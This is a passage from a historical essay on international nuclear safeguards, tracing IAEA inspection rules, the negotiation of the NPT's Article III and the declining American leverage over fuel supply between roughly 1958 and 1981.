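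10 tonnes × 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne × 0.9 grams = 9 kg of plutonium

That is slightly more than one bomb's worth. The Americans instead suggested a "means test", under which a country would get the exemption only if the IAEA found that it could not produce more than 2 kg of fissile material a year, given its general industrial development. The test addressed the danger more directly, but it would have required the agency to judge each customer's intentions and abilities before a sale, and the other suppliers thought it incompatible with bilateral trade.

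Talks on equipment went no better. The group partly agreed on a few critical technologies, such as gas centrifuges for enrichment, but never on a full list. France and South Africa refused to require safeguards on heavy water because they feared safeguards would put customers off heavy-water reactors. They pointed out that Norway was selling heavy water without controls. Britain would accept controls on equipment only if everyone else did.

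The suppliers eventually agreed on a joint position for the safeguards negotiations in Vienna, after accepting that the rules had to be mild enough for other countries to tolerate. They did not commit to applying those rules to their own sales. In 1962 and 1963 South Africa and Israel notified the IAEA of shipments to Israel of ten tonnes of uranium oxide in total. Israel promised to use the uranium peacefully, but nobody had the right to check. By the same calculation, that uranium could have yielded 7 to 8 kg of plutonium, close to the amount needed for one bomb.

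The common front was weakest on uranium ore and heavy water, where the United States had little or no lead and could not set conditions on its own.

### The first safeguards system

Writing separate rules for every shipment, as the Board had done for Japan, would have been slow and contentious. In May 1959 the staff proposed general rules, which an expert committee under Gunnar Randers, head of Norway's atomic energy institute, later simplified. In September 1960 the General Conference took note of the text by 43 votes to 19, with 2 abstentions. The Board approved it on 31 January 1961. Specialists call it INFCIRC/26, after its number among the agency's information circulars.

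India again led the opposition. Together with Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia, it proposed replacing the draft with a voluntary system that each country would run for itself. The Indian delegates argued that no government would accept controls that others could evade. They also warned that help with peaceful technology might advance military programmes by spreading know-how, which a system confined to peaceful plants could not prevent. The Polish governor said that controls would have been indispensable if a bank of fissile material really existed. He had a point, since the bank was supposed to justify inspections and was almost empty.

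The Board limited the system to research, test and power reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, together with their nuclear material and small research facilities. The IAEA wrote that the procedures were for its needs "in the immediate future". Governments had to submit reactor designs, keep records and report twice a year. Inspectors could audit the books, take samples and measure material, but could visit even the largest plants no more than six times a year. They could make a special inspection only after an unusual event that the government had reported or that nobody had foreseen.

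The limit of 100 megawatts did not separate harmless reactors from dangerous ones. A natural-uranium reactor just under the limit, running 292 days a year, could make:

100 megawatts × 292 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 26 kg of plutonium a year

That would be enough for three bombs. The limit left out commercial power stations, such as the British-built one at Tokai in Japan, which was to produce 585 megawatts of heat. The system also left out reprocessing plants and what officials called the second generation of material. If a country used plutonium from a safeguarded reactor to fuel another reactor, the safeguards did not cover the new plutonium made in the second reactor. Japan had objected to such coverage in its 1957 talks with the Americans, arguing that Article XII did not mention it.

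In June 1961 the Board added rules of conduct for inspectors. A government could reject any inspector, or withdraw its approval later. Except in an emergency, it would receive at least a week's notice with the inspector's name, the time and place of arrival, and the items to be inspected. It could also choose the inspector's route. The Statute had promised access "at all times to all places and data", but the governors gave up much of the surprise that makes an inspection useful. Fischer thinks many governments were shocked to find foreigners entering what were then their most advanced laboratories, and they feared industrial and military spying.

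Even supporters found the system unsatisfactory. In a working group's draft held by the National Security Archive, the British representative complained that the text left too many questions for the Board to settle case by case. Fischer quotes a later description of the final version as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history".

The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, when it checked the design of a "zero power" reactor in Norway. Physicists use such reactors to study chain reactions. The reactors run at such low power that they make practically no plutonium, so the visit could not show whether inspectors would detect cheating. That year the agency also agreed to safeguard research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo.

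### Force or persuasion: the Kennedy administration's debate

The new system gave the United States a common standard under which it could transfer its own inspections to the IAEA, as most of its agreements already allowed. In a transfer of safeguards, the United States continued to supply the fuel but signed a three-way agreement with the buyer and the IAEA, and agency inspectors replaced American ones.

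Japan had asked for such a transfer as early as September 1958. Nearly every other partner objected, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and did not want to be inspected by strangers, who might come from a hostile country. Ozga uses State Department correspondence to show that American officials knew in 1962 that many buyers considered the agency technically unqualified, badly run and a tool of Cold War politics, and that these buyers feared its inspectors might be spies.

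From 1961 to 1963, officials in the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission debated whether to force or persuade these partners to accept the IAEA. President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s, which made the need for one inspectorate that everybody recognised more urgent.

Reactors that ran on American fuel would need more of it, and the ten-year agreements of 1955 were due to expire in 1965. The United States could refuse to renew them unless inspections were transferred to the IAEA. But a buyer could respond by turning to natural uranium or to a supplier with looser conditions. Governments that gave in under threat might also go on voting against stronger safeguards in Vienna, where the United States needed their support. Some in the Commission saw another drawback to any transfer, because bilateral agreements gave the United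 States a say in where its material went and how it was used.

The administration generally chose persuasion. It had already begun to set an example by offering four of its own reactors for IAEA inspection. Three were research reactors, and the fourth was a power reactor at Piqua, Ohio, still under construction when the agency announced the offer. In 1956 none of the nuclear powers had volunteered a plant. The four reactors gave the agency's inspectors practice on different designs and let American diplomats say that the United States was not asking other countries to accept inspections it would not accept itself. This was only partly true, since the United States chose the four reactors and kept the rest of its nuclear industry closed to the inspectors.

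American negotiators also asked for less. They held that the supplier and the buyer, not the agency, should decide which kinds of help called for safeguards, and they treated safeguards of unlimited duration as a principle rather than a strict requirement. Later agreements also weakened some older American rights. The United States dropped its option to buy back surplus plutonium, and it could object to reprocessing only if the safeguards on it were inadequate. Cole accused Washington of letting its customers make their own rules.

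According to Fischer, the United States decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in every new or amended agreement except those with Euratom, and Britain followed. He says the partners reluctantly consented because many agreements were coming up for amendment and they still needed American supplies. In 1965 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a hearing on proposed agreements with Israel, Turkey, South Korea, Austria and Brazil, and it printed the IAEA's revised safeguards with them. Turkey's original agreement had reached the end of its ten years that June. The administration had avoided threatening to cut off any partner in the middle of an agreement, but a government that wanted more fuel had little choice but to accept IAEA safeguards.

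On 23 September 1963 Japan became the first country to sign an agreement with the United States and the IAEA that put all its American-supplied plants and fuel under agency safeguards. The plants included two large reactors and eleven smaller reactors and experimental assemblies. Britain and Japan announced that month that they would do the same for British-supplied plants, including Tokai.

The other transfers from American to IAEA inspection took years. American safeguards covered 62 facilities in 23 countries in October 1960. By June 1964 the IAEA had agreements covering 36 reactors in 11 countries, some of which had never been under American inspection. By June 1970 its Board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 78 reactors and 4 other plants. Atomic Energy Commission inspectors still made 52 inspections in five countries in 1969.

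### What American fuel obtained at Tarapur

India was the hardest test of American leverage. It had opposed safeguards since the negotiations on the Statute, and it had its own uranium. It had also bargained over safeguards with Canada in 1956. Canada was supplying a research reactor and half of its first load of fuel, and asked for safeguards on the fuel. India replied that its word was enough and hinted that it could turn to the Soviet Union. Canada also feared that France or Belgium would sell fuel without conditions, and stopped pressing for safeguards on the reactor.

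In February 1963 the Board agreed, without a dissenting vote, to extend the agency's safeguards to reactors of any size. India, which had fought the rules for small reactors, did not object. It wanted power stations by then, and Fischer suggests that its reason was commercial, since the extension would let the agency safeguard the power reactors that the United States and Canada were selling to India.

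The United States sold India two power reactors for Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay. They ran on enriched uranium, which India could not make. In their 1963 agreement, India accepted safeguards on the fuel and agreed that the IAEA would apply them. India chose the American reactors even though Moscow had been expected to offer one without inspections.

Ozga describes two points on which India held out. First, the safeguards applied to the fuel and not to the reactors, although the IAEA's 1961 rules allowed safeguards on equipment. The right to inspect therefore depended on American fuel being in the reactors. Second, India resisted when the Americans tried to use the negotiations to obtain IAEA safeguards on the heavy water they had sold earlier for the Canadian-designed research reactor. The Americans gave up when it became clear that they might lose the Tarapur agreement if they insisted.

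By a rough estimate, inspections would cover much more plutonium than they left out. India had invited bids for a 300-megawatt power station, which would produce about 900 megawatts of heat. At the 0.3 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day assumed earlier for the Italian power reactor, the station would make nearly 80 kg a year, or about ten bombs' worth, all under inspection. The 40-megawatt research reactor could make about 10 kg a year, enough for roughly one bomb, with no inspection. But its operators could easily remove the fuel early, which gives plutonium better suited to weapons, and India was building its own plant to separate it.

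In exchange for American supply, India accepted inspection of the larger flow of plutonium, although it rejected inspection in principle. The United States could not use supply to obtain inspection of a reactor that India already had and could fuel with its own uranium.

### Why the Soviet Union began to support safeguards

In 1961 the General Conference confirmed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist with American backing, as Cole's successor by 46 votes to 16, with 5 abstentions. Vassily Emelyanov, the Soviet governor, walked out and announced that he would neither speak to Eklund nor answer his letters. At the time, Soviet delegates described safeguards as a capitalist spider's web for strangling nuclear progress in developing countries. In June 1963, however, Emelyanov voted for the detailed rules on large reactors and told a startled Board that the Soviet Union had always regarded safeguards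 as the agency's most important task.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, who sat on the Board for France, attributed the change mainly to the thaw between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The same thaw led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963.

China probably played a part too. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that his experts had given the Chinese almost everything they asked for, and had packed a prototype bomb before he cancelled the shipment at the last moment. Fischer warns that Khrushchev was not always a reliable witness, but the Soviet Union had certainly helped China, which then became its enemy. Ozga found that Soviet agreements required buyers to return used fuel, and that most of the countries concerned accepted Soviet technicians, some of them trained to notice diversion, but China showed that even close control of an ally's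 programme might not last.

Fischer has no doubt that the underlying cause of Soviet support for safeguards was West Germany and its growing nuclear industry. Ozga adds Soviet concern about Japan. Concern about West Germany is the most convincing motive, but it does not explain the timing. Moscow had feared a German bomb throughout the 1950s, and in 1963 the Euratom agreement still kept the agency out of German plants. At best, supporting safeguards meant that the agency would have rules and trained inspectors ready if West Germany ever had to accept international inspection. The thaw with Washington and the break with China better explain why Soviet leaders acted when they did.

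None of these explanations involves American supply. The Soviet Union did not buy American reactors or fuel, and no inspector was going to visit Soviet plants. Its change of position is therefore the best evidence from these years that the safeguards system rested on a shared interest as well as on American leadership. American and Canadian pressure had got the first rules through a divided Board, and Soviet support then made it much easier to strengthen them.

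### What the 1965 system added

The Board gave final approval to the rules for large reactors on 26 February 1964 (IAEA, *The Agency's Safeguards*, 1964). Inspectors now had a right of access to the larger reactors at all times, and governments could be required to report monthly. The Board also asked Randers to lead a review of the whole system. His group finished within a year, and the result was INFCIRC/66. The opposition had shrunk considerably, as the votes in the General Conference show.

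| System | Reactors covered | General Conference vote |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 (1961) | Under 100 megawatts of heat | 43 to 19, with 2 abstentions |
| Extension (1964) | 100 megawatts and above | 57 to 4, with 6 abstentions |
| INFCIRC/66 (1965) | All | Unanimous |

INFCIRC/66 was clearer than the system it replaced, and Ozga identifies several ways it was also stricter. Inspectors could visit more often. They could make a special inspection if any government report gave them cause, not just after a report of an accident or loss. A country could export safeguarded material only under arrangements the agency accepted, which made it harder to escape inspection by moving material across a border. The rules also set out when safeguards could end.

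Under INFCIRC/66, safeguards could now follow plutonium through later generations. If a country fuelled a second reactor with plutonium from a safeguarded one, the new plutonium from the second reactor could also come under safeguards, and so could anything made from that. However, the text called it only "desirable" for agreements to provide for this, so a determined buyer could still bargain over it.

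The Board extended the system to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel fabrication plants in 1968, both times unanimously. The agency again tested its methods in the United States. In August and September 1967, ten inspectors carried out its first inspection of a reprocessing plant, staying at the plant in West Valley, New York, while it processed ten tons of used fuel from the Yankee power station. Fischer reports that less than 0.3% of the material was unaccounted for, well within the 1% error that the IAEA now expects at such plants. However, the operators were cooperating and the batch was small.

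Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 were still item-specific, so a government could allow inspections of an imported reactor while running a home-built one beside it that inspectors had no right to enter.

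## 1965 to 1977: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspection of whole countries

In 1965 an IAEA inspector could check only the plants and material that a government or its supplier had placed under safeguards. By the end of 1977 the agency had the right to check all the peaceful nuclear material in West Germany, Italy, Japan and dozens of other countries. The change came from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under Article III, every other member must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover home-built plants as well as imported ones.

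Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and China's first test, in October 1964, made a treaty more urgent. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva, in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, Mexico asked the IAEA to safeguard all its nuclear activities under a 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America, as Carlson and colleagues note. Mexico's agreement with the agency took effect in September 1968 and was the first to cover a whole country.

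### What Washington and Moscow wanted

The Soviet Union wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The United States had been promoting a multilateral force, a nuclear-armed fleet that NATO members would own and crew together, and the Soviet Union refused any treaty that would allow it. According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), the United States modified its plan, and the Soviet Union allegedly agreed to treat NATO's more limited nuclear sharing as permissible.

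Inspection was the biggest issue still open in 1966, according to George Bunn, who negotiated for the United States (Bunn 2006, *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*). The first American draft, of August 1965, asked countries only to "cooperate in facilitating" safeguards by the IAEA or an equivalent system. The wording was vague because the United States could not get the members of Euratom to agree on anything firmer. Belgium and the Netherlands would accept some outside inspection. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, and Bunn adds that both countries had doubts about permanently giving up the right to nuclear weapons.

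According to the Wilson Center (1967), the Soviet Union was insisting by April 1967 that Article III name only the IAEA. Soviet officials dismissed Euratom's safeguards as "self-inspection". They did not ask for inspectors in France because they accepted it as a nuclear-weapon state and would not open their own civil plants to inspectors either.

Some State Department officials, worried about relations with West Germany and Italy, proposed leaving inspection out of the treaty. Congress wanted it included. An internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later released by the State Department, gives the safeguards article, Article III, as an example of Congress's influence on policy. In August 1967 the two co-chairmen presented identical drafts of the treaty with Article III left blank.

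### The draft of 1 September 1967

Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, had suggested a compromise in which Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. The Germans and Italians were unconvinced, and the American negotiators had orders not to go beyond positions that had already failed.

Bunn and a colleague went beyond them anyway. Bunn had got to know Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation on walks in the mountains near Geneva, and Timerbaev proposed that countries might accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group without the treaty mentioning Euratom. Two Americans and two Soviets worked out a text, and each side told its own government that the other had drafted it. William Foster, the head of the American delegation,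 privately told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that it was a joint draft.

The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* maintains the fiction that the text was a Soviet compromise. In it, the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, presents the text on 1 September as his own compromise, and Foster calls it a considerable departure from the earlier Soviet position. Bunn was writing almost forty years later, but the telegram's mention of working-level talks in the preceding days supports his account.

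| Version of Article III | Who inspects | What they inspect | Euratom's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| American draft, August 1965 | The IAEA or an equivalent system | Peaceful activities, with no firm obligation | Could claim to be equivalent |
| Soviet position, mid-1967 | The IAEA | Peaceful activities, including plants | No role |
| Draft of 1 September 1967 | The IAEA | All nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the plants that hold it | Unnamed, but members may negotiate together |
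| Treaty text, 1968 | The IAEA, under an agreement that each state or group negotiates | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Unnamed, but members may negotiate together |

Foster argued for the group option on practical grounds. Euratom legally owned the fissile material in its members' civil programmes, and even officials of the host countries needed Euratom's consent to enter four of its facilities. If Moscow wanted those facilities inspected, the IAEA would have to make an agreement with Euratom.

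### Why West Germany, Italy and Japan resisted

The part of the agency's history covering the autumn of 1967, which the U.S. Department of State has released, records the allies' objections week by week. West Germany complained that the draft did not say the IAEA would verify Euratom's system instead of replacing it. German officials also feared that the IAEA's ordinary safeguards might apply automatically if the two organisations had not agreed within about two years, which diplomats called the guillotine. They thought France might use a collapse of Euratom to escape inspection altogether.

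Italy wanted five years. One Italian official argued that his country's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return, and that investment in nuclear plants would move to France, which would not be inspected. Japan did not belong to Euratom, but its industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules and worried that the treaty would make them permanent. The Japanese ambassador in Geneva said that checking the flow of material should be enough, without a general right to inspect plants.

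These were partly commercial fears, because firms in the nuclear-weapon states would not have to run the risk of industrial spying by inspectors.

Euratom's officials used their 1958 agreement with the United States to argue for limits on IAEA inspection under the new treaty. In October 1967 the European Commission proposed giving the IAEA the same limited right to verify Euratom's system that the United States had accepted in 1958. It had already told member governments that Euratom could not accept more verification from the IAEA than it did from the United States. The American arms control agency thought there was "virtually no chance" of a deal on those terms.

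Rusk's officials disagreed about how hard to push. On 5 October the United States told its allies that it was prepared to accept the September draft but would seek improvements. It expected the final arrangement to involve more than reading Euratom's paperwork but less than duplicating its inspections. But it had promised to consult West Germany, and Walter Stoessel, a senior State Department official, warned that negotiating without the allies' consent would cause a major confrontation with West Germany and Italy. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked Rusk whether they could finish the draft within a day, Rusk said no, because Euratom's members had not yet met.

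On 12 October two senior German officials reportedly advised Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger to defeat the treaty. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, persuaded him to take a more moderate position.

Britain suggested that countries should undertake to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated" with the IAEA, instead of the existing IAEA safeguards. American officials thought Moscow would reject the boldest versions of this proposal, but the final treaty text is very close to one of them. The treaty also omits the sentence extending the procedures to plants. The co-chairmen presented a complete treaty on 18 January 1968. It left the details of inspection to negotiations in Vienna, where the countries facing inspection would have more votes.

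### The American offer to open its own plants

The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. The United States and Britain tried to make this more acceptable to other countries by offering to put their own civil plants under IAEA safeguards. President Lyndon Johnson announced the American offer in December 1967, excluding only activities of direct national security significance. The offer covered far more than the four reactors that the United States had opened to IAEA inspectors earlier in the decade.

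The offer was meant to win the consent of industrial countries that resented unequal treatment. Canada said it would reconsider its objections if Washington and London made the commitment public. Brandt wrote to Rusk that his government had already dropped its demand that safeguards apply to everyone, and would accept voluntary inspection of the two Western powers if France stayed under Euratom's controls. Foster used the offer to argue that Euratom would not have to accept anything the United States would not accept. Italy said it was still not satisfied.

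The offer required little of Washington. Carlson and colleagues explain that, under the agreements the nuclear-weapon states eventually signed, each state chooses which plants to list and can withdraw them. When the IAEA was short of money, it usually cut inspections in these states first, since a country that already has the bomb has little reason to divert civil plutonium to weapons. The offer partly answered the commercial complaint, because an American company could no longer count on keeping inspectors out. But the American agreement did not enter into force until 1980.

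### The committee that wrote the model agreement

In April 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up a committee to decide what a safeguards agreement under the treaty should contain. It met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971, and nearly 50 countries took part. Any IAEA member could attend, so India, Pakistan, Israel, Argentina, South Africa and France helped write rules for a treaty they had not signed. The committee produced a model agreement known as INFCIRC/153.

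Roehrlich, who used the IAEA's archives, regards the committee's work as partly a renegotiation of the treaty. The first problem was how the agency would know where a country's nuclear material was. Myron Kratzer, of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued for giving it as much information as possible. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport 2022), a review of Roehrlich's later book, describes the American position as allowing the agency to use sources beyond a government's declaration. Kratzer lost the argument, and under the model agreement the IAEA must ask for only "the minimum amount of information and data" that its duties require. Inspections start from what each government declares.

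South Africa tried to go further, proposing that inspectors concern themselves "solely with the material reported upon by the State" and with whatever came from that material. A government could then have left a stock of plutonium out of its report, and the IAEA would have had no legal ground to ask about it. Otto Lendvai, the Hungarian delegate, objected that each state would decide for itself what to declare. Most delegations agreed with him and rejected the proposal.

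The agency therefore kept a right to question declarations but got few means of doing so. Paragraph 2 of the model agreement gives it the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all peaceful nuclear material in the country, declared or not. Yet the committee deleted the definition of "verification" from the glossary because delegates could not agree how far verification should go. According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA thought at the time that its inspectors had no practical way to detect a wholly separate secret programme, and that governments would not tolerate inspectors roaming around looking for one. It expected governments with intelligence services to pass on what they found. Iraq exposed this weakness in 1991.

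Other gaps were deliberate. Uranium producers lobbied successfully to keep ore and ore concentrate outside the main safeguards procedures, which begin when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, so a country that makes arrangements with the IAEA may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine. No country had used this provision by 2020.

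### What inspectors may do, and how often

The model agreement provides for three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check a country's first declaration and any material entering or leaving it. Routine inspections follow a plan for each plant and take place only at agreed "strategic points", where inspectors can measure the material or check seals and cameras. Special inspections are for when the IAEA finds a government's information inadequate. They can include undeclared places if the government agrees after consultation. Werner Ungerer, the West German delegate, called special inspections the most delicate part of the process, and the IAEA has hardly ever used them.

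The agreement also caps routine inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium:

maximum inspector-days per year = 30 × √(kilograms of plutonium)

The plutonium counted is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger. A reprocessing plant that separates 800 kg a year can receive about 850 inspector-days, enough to keep two inspectors there every day. A plant four times the size can receive only twice as many days, even though the same percentage error hides four times as much plutonium. Reactors get an average of 50 inspector-days a year each.

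These limits followed from a modest aim. Article III refers to safeguards "with a view to preventing" diversion. The Italian delegate pointed out that an inspector cannot prevent a government from taking its own material and can only notice that it has. The committee settled on "timely detection" of the loss of a significant quantity, and on deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The aim covers diversion for "purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb. This matters because the proof would probably be in a place that inspectors could not enter.

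The IAEA later set time limits for "timely" detection. It aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in used fuel within three months, and of natural or low enriched uranium within a year. Since a prepared government would need only seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, an inspection a month after the metal was taken could come about three weeks too late. Deterrence depends on the government expecting to be caught and fearing how other countries would respond.

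Several delegates preferred to talk about confidence. The Japanese delegate said safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder", and South Africa did not want a police force. The political scientist George Quester warned in 1970 that inspectors tend to become too friendly with the industries they inspect. When the committee finished, Ungerer sat at a piano and sang a song he had made up about the negotiations, with the chorus "We agree!"

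### Euratom's inspectors under IAEA verification

Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty in 1968 and 1969 but withheld ratification. According to Bunn, this gave them a strong bargaining position in Vienna, because they could stay out permanently if they disliked the result. The treaty was aimed largely at West Germany, so it was of little use to Moscow unless West Germany joined.

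On 5 April 1973 the IAEA signed an agreement with Euratom and seven of its members, including Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined. Under the agreement, Euratom's inspectors still keep the accounts and inspect plants, and the IAEA verifies their findings, as in Fisher's comparison with bookkeepers and accountants. IAEA inspectors can do much of their work by observing Euratom's inspections, but they also have the right to make independent measurements.

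The original five ratified the treaty together in May 1975, and the agreement took effect in February 1977. Japan, which wanted treatment as good as Euratom's, ratified in 1976 and got a similar arrangement for its national inspectors.

Both sides could claim success, because IAEA inspectors had entered the region that Washington had closed to them in 1958 and Euratom had kept its own system. The weakness of the arrangement was that the IAEA mostly observed Euratom's inspections, so it depended on Euratom's honesty. But Euratom included several governments, some of which had good reason to watch West Germany, so collusion in a theft was less likely than in a purely national system.

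### How far American leverage explains the result

Several scholars give American power much of the credit for the treaty. In a summary of this research, Bell and colleagues (2023) list West Germany, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to abandon weapons programmes. They add that the United States used its influence over civil nuclear programmes and talked reluctant governments into signing the NPT.

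The United States was still by far the largest seller of enriched fuel outside the Soviet bloc, so many countries had IAEA inspectors in their American-supplied plants before they signed the treaty. For them, it extended a familiar obligation. Japan came to Vienna with more experience of inspection than any other country.

It is harder to show that offers of nuclear supply brought countries into the treaty. Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls on members to share technology. Dane Swango, whose research Jane Vaynman reviews in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), finds this a weak inducement. It appealed mostly to countries without nuclear industries, while Washington was most worried about countries that already had them. The United States also continued to help countries outside the treaty, so a government could get a reactor without joining.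 For West Germany, the right to enrich uranium and separate plutonium mattered more than any American help, and Bunn says that denying that right was out of the question.

The alliance gave Bonn some leverage over Washington too. In principle, the United States could have threatened to withdraw the forces defending West Germany or to cut off fuel. The memoranda that reached Rusk in the autumn of 1967 instead discuss deadlines, assurances and the danger of a quarrel with Bonn. Although its allies depended on it for their defence, the United States spent weeks waiting for their "green light".

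Nicholas Miller, another reviewer in the same forum, argues that if a technological lead produces strict rules, the strictest should have come in the 1950s, when the American and Soviet lead was largest. Instead, both governments spent those years spreading nuclear technology to friendly countries. They agreed on the treaty only after the Chinese test, when their lead had been shrinking for more than a decade. Miller concludes that they were learning from experience. A supplier explanation can account for part of the delay, since there were few plants to inspect in 1956 and the first agency-wide rules dated only from 1961. It does not explain why the obligation became much broader after the lead had shrunk.

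### The argument that the superpowers colluded

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) offer an explanation that starts from both superpowers and combines two older views of the treaty. One view is that the treaty is a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly give up the bomb because they prefer a world where their neighbours do the same. The other is that it is a cartel, through which the nuclear powers protect their privileges by force and bribery.

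In their game-theoretic model, each view is incomplete. Some governments will want the bomb even if nearly everyone else renounces it, so someone has to coerce them. Coercion takes money and goodwill, and the superpowers will commit enough of both only if such governments are few. As an illustration, suppose that stopping one determined country takes 1 unit of these resources and the superpowers will commit no more than 10. They can police 5 holdouts out of 100 countries but not 60. The bargain keeps the number of holdouts small, and the threat of enforcement reassures other governments that their restraint will not leave them at a disadvantage.

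The superpowers also have to act together. If Washington alone punished an ally for seeking the bomb, Moscow might court that ally or let its own clients build weapons. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states.

Coe and Vaynman explain the timing by arguing that each superpower at first saw advantages in helping selected friends towards the bomb. France and China then became harder to control as they acquired weapons, and both superpowers concluded that nuclear allies were more trouble than they were worth. The evidence includes documents on how the treaty was negotiated and enforced, and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. Coe and Vaynman find that both superpowers pressed such countries, and that neither helped the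 other's allies that wanted the bomb. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Geneva talks fit this account well, because negotiators from rival blocs wrote Article III together, hid its authorship from their own governments, and exempted their own countries from it. In September 1967 a memorandum by the European Commission (1967) noted that the American and Soviet positions were converging.

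Leopoldo Nuti, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), accepts that the two superpowers worked together but disputes the cause. He thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to destroy American cities forced them to stabilise Europe, and that the treaty was one result. In his view, Moscow's main concern was always Germany, not China. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai that quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN as saying that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. This evidence counts against the theory that the superpowers opposed new nuclear states in general, but much less against the claim that they cooperated.

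Roehrlich, in the same forum, asks how the theory explains the two governments' joint creation of the IAEA in the 1950s, when it says they were still tempted to arm their allies. One answer is that safeguards on other countries' reactors required little sacrifice from them, while a treaty meant giving up plans such as the multilateral force. Julia Macdonald notes that the model assumes two superpowers that share the burden, and asks what happens when only one is left or when a country such as China has different interests.

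Nuti's explanation and Coe and Vaynman's account for a treaty covering whole countries better than American supply does, because Moscow's consent was essential and Washington could not obtain it by supplying fuel. They explain less about what the inspection rules contained. If the superpowers could have dictated the rules, Kratzer would probably have got the information he wanted and Euratom would not have waited nine years to admit the IAEA. The countries facing inspection won those points because the treaty would have failed in its main purpose if they had not joined.

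## 1970 to 1992: the end of the American fuel monopoly and the turn to agreements among suppliers

When the NPT entered into force in 1970, a country outside the Soviet bloc that wanted a power reactor usually bought it from an American company, and it relied on the US government to enrich the fuel. Ten years later, other suppliers were winning more than half of reactor exports and competing to enrich the fuel. Despite this competition, the conditions of sale became stricter. In 1992 the main exporters agreed to supply only countries with comprehensive safeguards, a condition the United States had failed to get them to accept in 1975.

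### How the American share fell

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tracked the decline in several reports. *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977) used industry figures on export orders. *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) covered exports outside the communist countries, and *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) updated the count.

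| Period | American share of power reactor exports |
|---|---|
| Up to 1972 | 85% |
| 1970 to 1973 | 86% |
| 1973 to 1975 | 42% |
| 1974 to 1979 | under 50% |
| March 1978 to early 1981 | 4 reactors out of 12 |

These percentages come from small numbers, so one large customer could change them. From 1975 to 1977, American, French and West German companies sold a total of 18 reactors abroad, and Iran ordered six of them. Some of the new competitors had learned the business from Americans. Framatome, the main French manufacturer, built its reactors under licence from a US company.

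The American position had been even stronger in enrichment. According to GAO, the United States had a monopoly on enriching uranium for reactors outside the communist countries. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units, which express the effort needed to raise the share of uranium-235. A large power reactor needs very roughly 100,000 units a year.

In 1974 the US government stopped accepting new contracts for uranium enrichment until it could build more capacity, because it had already promised as much as its three plants could deliver. The suspension lasted almost four years and left most of the world's users without a known source of future fuel. West German officials thought the decision capricious. The suspension also gave customers to other governments that were already developing enrichment.

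| Supplier | Owners | Method | Capacity in separative work units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US government | Gaseous diffusion | 27.3 million, after improvements due in 1983 |
| Eurodif | France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Iran | Gaseous diffusion | 2.3 million planned for 1979, 10.7 million for 1982 |
| Urenco | Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands | Centrifuges | about 75,000 in three pilot plants in 1977 |

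Eurodif was the more immediate competitor, with a planned output about two-fifths of the American total. Urenco could barely have fuelled one large reactor in 1977, but its centrifuges used only about 5% as much electricity as diffusion plants. The Soviet Union was also selling to the West, and by 1980 GAO counted it among the competitors for enrichment contracts. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) reports that in the mid-1970s Moscow was negotiating to supply power plants to Finland and Japan and highly enriched uranium to West Germany.

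The shortage then turned into a glut. Utilities built fewer reactors than they had planned, and by 1981 the US Department of Energy was running its enrichment plants at about 40% of capacity. The United States lost leverage both times, because in 1974 it could not promise fuel to new customers in return for better behaviour, and by 1981 customers could get fuel elsewhere.

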